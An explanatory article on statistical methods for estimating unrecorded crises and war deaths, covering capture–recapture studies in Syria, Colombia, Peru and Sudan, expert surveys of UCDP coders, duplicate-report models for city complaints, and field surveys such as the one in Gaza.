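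| Crises on both lists | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | None, because the formula divides by zero |
| 1 | 41% | 100 |
| 2 | 20% | 50 |
| 3 or more | 6% | 33 or fewer |

Pooling can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the first list includes each crisis with probability 0.8 in one region and 0.1 in the other, and the second list does the reverse. Each list still has 90 crises, but they share only 16. The pooled estimate is then 506, although there are only 200 crises.

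Dividing crises by region cannot help estimate those that have no chance of appearing on any list. Adding a third region with 100 such crises changes none of the counts, so the estimate stays at 200 when the true number is 300.

### Killings in Syria and Colombia

Researchers have widely used the method to count people killed in wars, usually under the name multiple systems estimation. A person is also easier to match across lists than a flood, which one database may record as a single event and another as seven.

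Most of these studies use more than two lists. With three lists, a recorded death can appear in seven combinations, such as on the first and third only. Statistical models use these combinations to allow for some dependence between lists. Seven lists have 127 combinations, many of which may contain no deaths. Newer models sort the dead into hidden groups whose members have similar chances of appearing on each list. But *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) explains that every model has to extend the pattern it finds among recorded deaths to unrecorded ones. A model can therefore fit the lists well and still give the wrong total.

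The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit, applied the method to Syria for the UN human rights office, OHCHR. According to OHCHR's *Civilian deaths in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2023), eight sources recorded 350,209 different people killed between March 2011 and March 2021, including combatants. UN News (2022) reports 143,350 documented civilian deaths and an estimated 163,537 more, a total of 306,887. The documented count therefore missed more than half of the estimated civilian deaths. The total leaves out people who died because the war cut off food, medicine or other essentials.

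In Colombia, HRDAG worked with the country's truth commission and special peace court to combine 112 databases. Many records didn't show whether a killing was part of the armed conflict. JEP-CEV-HRDAG (2022), the project's technical report, counts 374,567 homicides that were clearly part of the conflict and another 104,050 that might have been. To help fill such gaps, the researchers trained a neural network on the text in the original records, which could include the weapon or the victim's job. They classified about 76,000 of the uncertain homicides as part of the conflict and then estimated how many victims no database had recorded.

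| Type of violence | Documented victims, after filling gaps | Estimated total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 450,666 | 813,707 | 777,852–852,756 |
| Forced disappearance | 121,768 | 214,418 | 204,395–225,410 |
| Kidnapping | 50,770 | 82,765 | 74,768–92,849 |
| Recruitment of children | 16,238 | 32,806 | 27,101–40,828 |

These figures come from the version on the truth commission's website. Rozo Ángel and Gargiulo report in *Analyzing patterns of violence in Colombia using more than 100 databases* that HRDAG has since corrected some errors in that version.

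The ranges look narrow given that nearly half of each number is estimated. They measure how precise the estimates are if the model is right. According to the project's report, nobody can measure the remaining bias because the true numbers are unknown. The researchers made no such estimate for forced displacement, because one government register held so much of the data that comparing lists would have added little. They reported only the 7.75 million documented victims.

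### The dispute over Peru

Peru's truth commission estimated in 2003 that about 69,280 people died in the country's armed conflict between 1980 and 2000, nearly three times the number of records it had. It attributed 46% of the deaths to Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, and 30% to the state. This mattered politically because most of the lists human rights groups had compiled mainly recorded killings by the state.

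The data on Shining Path's victims were badly suited to capture–recapture. The commission's own list had 9,034 of them, while none of the other five lists had more than 294. So the analysts estimated the deaths caused by Shining Path and the state together, then subtracted their estimate for the state alone.

In *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012), the economist Silvio Rendón objected that the data could not support a projection because too many killings appeared in only one source, and that the subtraction inflated the result. He later estimated that Shining Path caused 18,341 deaths, compared with the commission's estimate of 31,331.

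HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* replies that Rendón's figure is lower than the 19,636 Shining Path victims already on the lists. That count includes deaths with no named perpetrator that a statistical procedure attributed to the group. Even without those deaths, the lists that Manrique-Vallier and colleagues later combined name Shining Path as the killer of 17,687 people. If Rendón is right, the group killed only about 650 others, including any of the 3,216 recorded victims whose killer is unknown. His estimate is almost certainly too low, but that doesn't show that the subtraction is valid.

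Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, who had all worked on the original estimate, accept that the subtraction was a major weakness. They had recovered a government list of 20,468 victims, 12,442 of them attributed to Shining Path, so they could estimate the group's killings directly instead. The result was about 30,000, close to the original figure. For the whole conflict, they give a cautious estimate of 58,234 deaths and a less cautious one of 65,958, both below the commission's total.

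Their preliminary results show how strongly the total depends on dividing the country into regions.

| Division of the country | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,562 | 67,470–111,808 |
| 12 regions | 64,212 | 56,634–73,063 |
| 26 regions | 59,900 | 56,518–67,089 |

Here, pooling raised the estimate, probably because different lists covered different areas more fully. Analysts could choose the regions that produce the answer they want, so two of the researchers ran the calculations without showing the results to the third, who decided how to divide the regions further.

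The argument over responsibility continues. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), a reanalysis of the commission's data, attributes more killings to Shining Path than to the state, and more disappearances to the state than to Shining Path. But it attributes more killings and more disappearances to unidentified perpetrators than to either group.

### Khartoum has an estimate and West Kordofan doesn't

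The method can also produce an estimate during a war. In *War-time mortality in Sudan*, Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues (2025) compiled three lists of people who had died since fighting began in April 2023. One came from a public online survey, another from a survey shared through private networks, and the third from obituaries on social media.

An estimated 61,202 people died from all causes in Khartoum State in the first 14 months of the war, about 95% of whom were on none of the lists. The 95% interval for total deaths runs from 22,286 to 209,151. Violence caused an estimated 26,024 of the deaths, more than the 20,178 that ACLED recorded for the whole country. But the interval for violent deaths starts at 12,571, so the true number could be lower than ACLED's.

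Matching records was a large source of uncertainty. Many Sudanese people share a few common names, and records often left out some of a person's names. Under the most extreme matching rules, the estimate for all deaths ranged from 21,000 to 211,000. More plausible rules gave fairly stable estimates for all deaths, but the estimate for violent deaths still ranged from about 7,000 to 26,000.

All three lists depended heavily on people who had internet access or knew someone who did. If the same families tended to appear on every list, the true toll is probably higher than the estimate. The researchers adjusted for the cause and month of death and for how often people had reported each person, but they had too little data to estimate deaths separately for different groups. Children made up only 1.6% to 5% of the deaths on each list, which the researchers consider implausibly low.

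Khartoum is the only state with an estimate. In West Kordofan, where El Nuhud flooded in 2018, the three lists recorded one, zero and two deaths. When the researchers saw that data from other states were too sparse, they put more effort into collecting social media posts from Khartoum. This was a sensible way to get one usable result, but the method for finding unrecorded deaths still worked only in the state with the most records.

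Even one well-studied village can have too few records for a precise estimate. *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings* used lists with 162 deaths in the village of Abu Haraz and estimated that another 203 were missing, with an interval of 41 to 1,344. Lists may also stop when people most need them. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* had three lists of people killed in protests up to the end of February 2019, but only one for the following five weeks, so there was no overlap to analyse.

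### Asking the people who compile the records

When researchers don't have several lists, they can ask experts how wrong the recorded numbers are likely to be. Vesco and colleagues did this by surveying the coders at UCDP, the Swedish conflict database, and described their method in a 2024 draft.

Fifteen coders took part in a workshop on uncertainty, and 13 then completed a questionnaire on their own. For each of 19 death tolls, from 0 to 100,000, they imagined that UCDP had recorded it as its best estimate for an event and rated how likely the true number was to fall within various ranges. For a recorded toll of 13, for example, one coder gave a 64% chance that it was exactly right, about 15% that it was too high and about 21% that it was too low.

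The researchers then turned these answers into a range for any recorded toll:

1. They fitted a curve to each answer, with a spike at the recorded number and a long tail towards higher ones.
2. They used regression to estimate how the curve's shape changes with the recorded toll. This let them draw curves for numbers that weren't in the questionnaire.
3. To get a range for a whole country, they drew a random toll from the curve for each event, added up the tolls, and repeated this 1,000 times.

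The coders also know coding conventions that outsiders may not notice. If a news report says "many" people died, UCDP records three deaths. If it says "dozens", UCDP records 24, which the coders think is sometimes too high.

On average, the curves imply that an event with one recorded death really had about two, while one with 100 recorded deaths had about 130. The coders tended to think the records were too high only when they exceeded 23,000 deaths. For Syria in 2020–2022, the estimated total was almost 60% above UCDP's count, because most of its events were small. For Ethiopia, where a single event had 75,340 deaths, the estimate was close to the recorded total. But there was about a 10% chance that UCDP had missed at least 10,000 deaths there, and about the same chance that it had overcounted by at least 10,000.

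These ranges describe what 13 colleagues believe, and the colleagues could all be wrong in the same way. Drawing each event's toll separately also lets errors cancel out in the total, but if a government suppresses every death toll in a country, the actual errors won't cancel and the range will be too narrow.

A more serious problem for blind spots is that the final model does not distinguish between countries with good and bad information. The coders answered separately for each, but the model leaves the distinction out so that it can work for any event. Two events with the same recorded toll and type of violence therefore get the same range, even if reporters visited one and nobody could reach the other. The method also covers only events UCDP has recorded, as Vesco and colleagues state, so a district with no recorded attacks still has an estimate of zero.

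### Learning from repeated complaints

City governments have a similar problem finding out about fallen trees and broken pavements. New York's 311 line receives more than three million reports a year, but a neighbourhood with few complaints may have few problems or residents who seldom call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguish between these explanations using duplicate reports about the same incident.

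Nobody knows when a tree fell if nobody reported it, so the calculation starts with the first report. Analysts count how many more reports arrive before the city deals with the tree, then divide by the number of days. This gives λ, the average number of reports per day about one incident. If reports arrive independently and an incident lasts T days, the share of incidents that get at least one report is:

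share reported = 1 − e^(−λ × T)

The table shows an invented example in which every fallen tree stays in place for ten days.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Trees reported | 100 | 50 |
| Further reports per tree per day (λ) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Estimated share of trees reported | 86% | 39% |
| Estimated number of fallen trees | 116 | 127 |

District B has half as many reports of fallen trees, but probably more fallen trees. According to *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which applies AI to complaints in New York, the duplicate method revealed large social and economic differences in how quickly people reported problems. These differences appeared in over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 from Chicago, and remained after adjusting for the type of incident. The paper also warns that its own system would carry over these differences, because it uses the number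 of complaints to measure whether neighbourhoods get equal treatment.

Analysts can also use the locations of reports. If a storm floods nine blocks and a tenth block in the middle sends no complaint, the tenth has probably flooded too. Suppose its neighbours' reports suggest an 80% chance that it flooded, and residents there report 30% of floods. If it sends no report and false reports never occur, the chance that it flooded is:

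(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 74%

If residents reported 95% of floods, the same lack of reports would lower the chance of a flood to 17%. A lack of reports, like silence on social media, is informative only if one knows how often people there normally report.

Inspections can supply information that residents' reports miss. *Scaling the Queue* describes a spatial model that combines plentiful but biased reports with a small number of unbiased government inspection ratings. The model uses the places that have inspections to estimate what reports miss in similar places without them.

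### Could these models work across countries?

The duplicate method would work for crises only if the repeated reports were independent. Twenty news sites that reprint one agency's story look like 20 reports of a flood, but they show only that one reporter heard about it. Software would need to recognise reprints, including translated ones, and still match separate accounts of the same crisis when they spell a village's name differently.

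Recorded crises would also have to be similar to unrecorded ones. A city can compare one fallen tree with another, but a massacre in a remote district may reach the news only because a survivor had a phone. A reporting rate estimated from that massacre would be too high for the district's other massacres, so the model would underestimate how many are missing. If a district has no recorded crises, the model has to estimate its reporting rate entirely from other places.

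Spatial models work only if neighbouring places face similar risks. That assumption is reasonable for river floods and storms, but attackers can destroy one village and leave the next alone. Reporting habits can also change abruptly at a border, where the language, phone network and censorship may all differ. If a model treats such a change as a real difference in risk, it will rate a country with few reports as safe.

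All these problems are easier to handle with some reliable checks in every type of place the model covers. New York has inspectors who can visit any street, but a model that covers 50 countries and has field checks in only ten would have to assume that people in the other 40 report crises much as people in those ten do. Satellite images can fill part of this gap for floods, but for killings and disease, someone usually has to ask people in the area.

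### Going to ask

The most direct way to find unrecorded crises is to choose places at random, without relying on instruments or earlier reports, and ask the people there what happened. The survey can include more of the places where records are likely to be poor, if analysts correct for this afterwards. Suppose a region has 800 villages with a phone signal and 200 without, and interviewers visit 40 of each. They find that violence harmed people in two of the villages with a signal and eight of those without. The estimates are 2/40 × 800 = 40 affected villages with a signal and 8/40 × 200 = 40 without, or 80 affected villages in total. Treating the 80 visited villages as one ordinary sample would give 10/80 × 1,000 = 125, which is much too high.

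Surveys can help estimate deaths that official counts miss. In Gaza, researchers interviewed a representative sample of about 2,000 families and estimated that at least 75,200 people had died violently between October 2023 and January 2025, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. The Gaza Ministry of Health had reported about 49,000 deaths for the same period. The researchers also estimated about 8,000 additional non-violent deaths from causes such as malnutrition and illness.

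*Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* notes that some people suspected the ministry of inflating its figures, while others thought it was missing deaths. Recent studies had found no evidence of systematic over-reporting. More reports from the same hospitals might not settle the dispute, but the survey helps because it points towards a large undercount.

Surveys also miss some deaths. If an attack kills a whole family, nobody is left in the household to answer. Interviewers can partly get around this by asking people about siblings, friends or neighbours, which also lets refugees describe deaths in places that no survey team can enter. But people may change their answers for political or military reasons. *Survey Estimates of Wartime Mortality* (King and Mukaigawara, 2025) develops statistical methods for cases where researchers suspect this.

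The cost of a survey rises quickly when crises are rare. If violence harmed people in 2% of villages, a survey would need a random sample of about 750 villages to estimate that share to within one percentage point. Each visit requires transport, interviewers who speak the local language and often a permit. Remote villages take the longest to reach.

In a war, danger can be a greater obstacle to surveys than cost. Dahab and colleagues say that teams had surveyed Sudanese refugees in Chad, but insecurity limited similar surveys inside Sudan. They knew of no published mortality estimate based on a representative sample inside the country, so they turned to online lists. People who answer questions may also fear reprisals, and OHCHR warns that people who document deaths as they happen can put themselves at risk.

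A survey team should leave out a village it can't visit safely, rather than replace it with an easier one and report the sample as complete. If 12 of 80 selected villages are too dangerous to visit, the results describe only the areas the team could reach. The team should publish the number and locations of the omitted villages with its estimate, because those villages may have suffered the worst violence.
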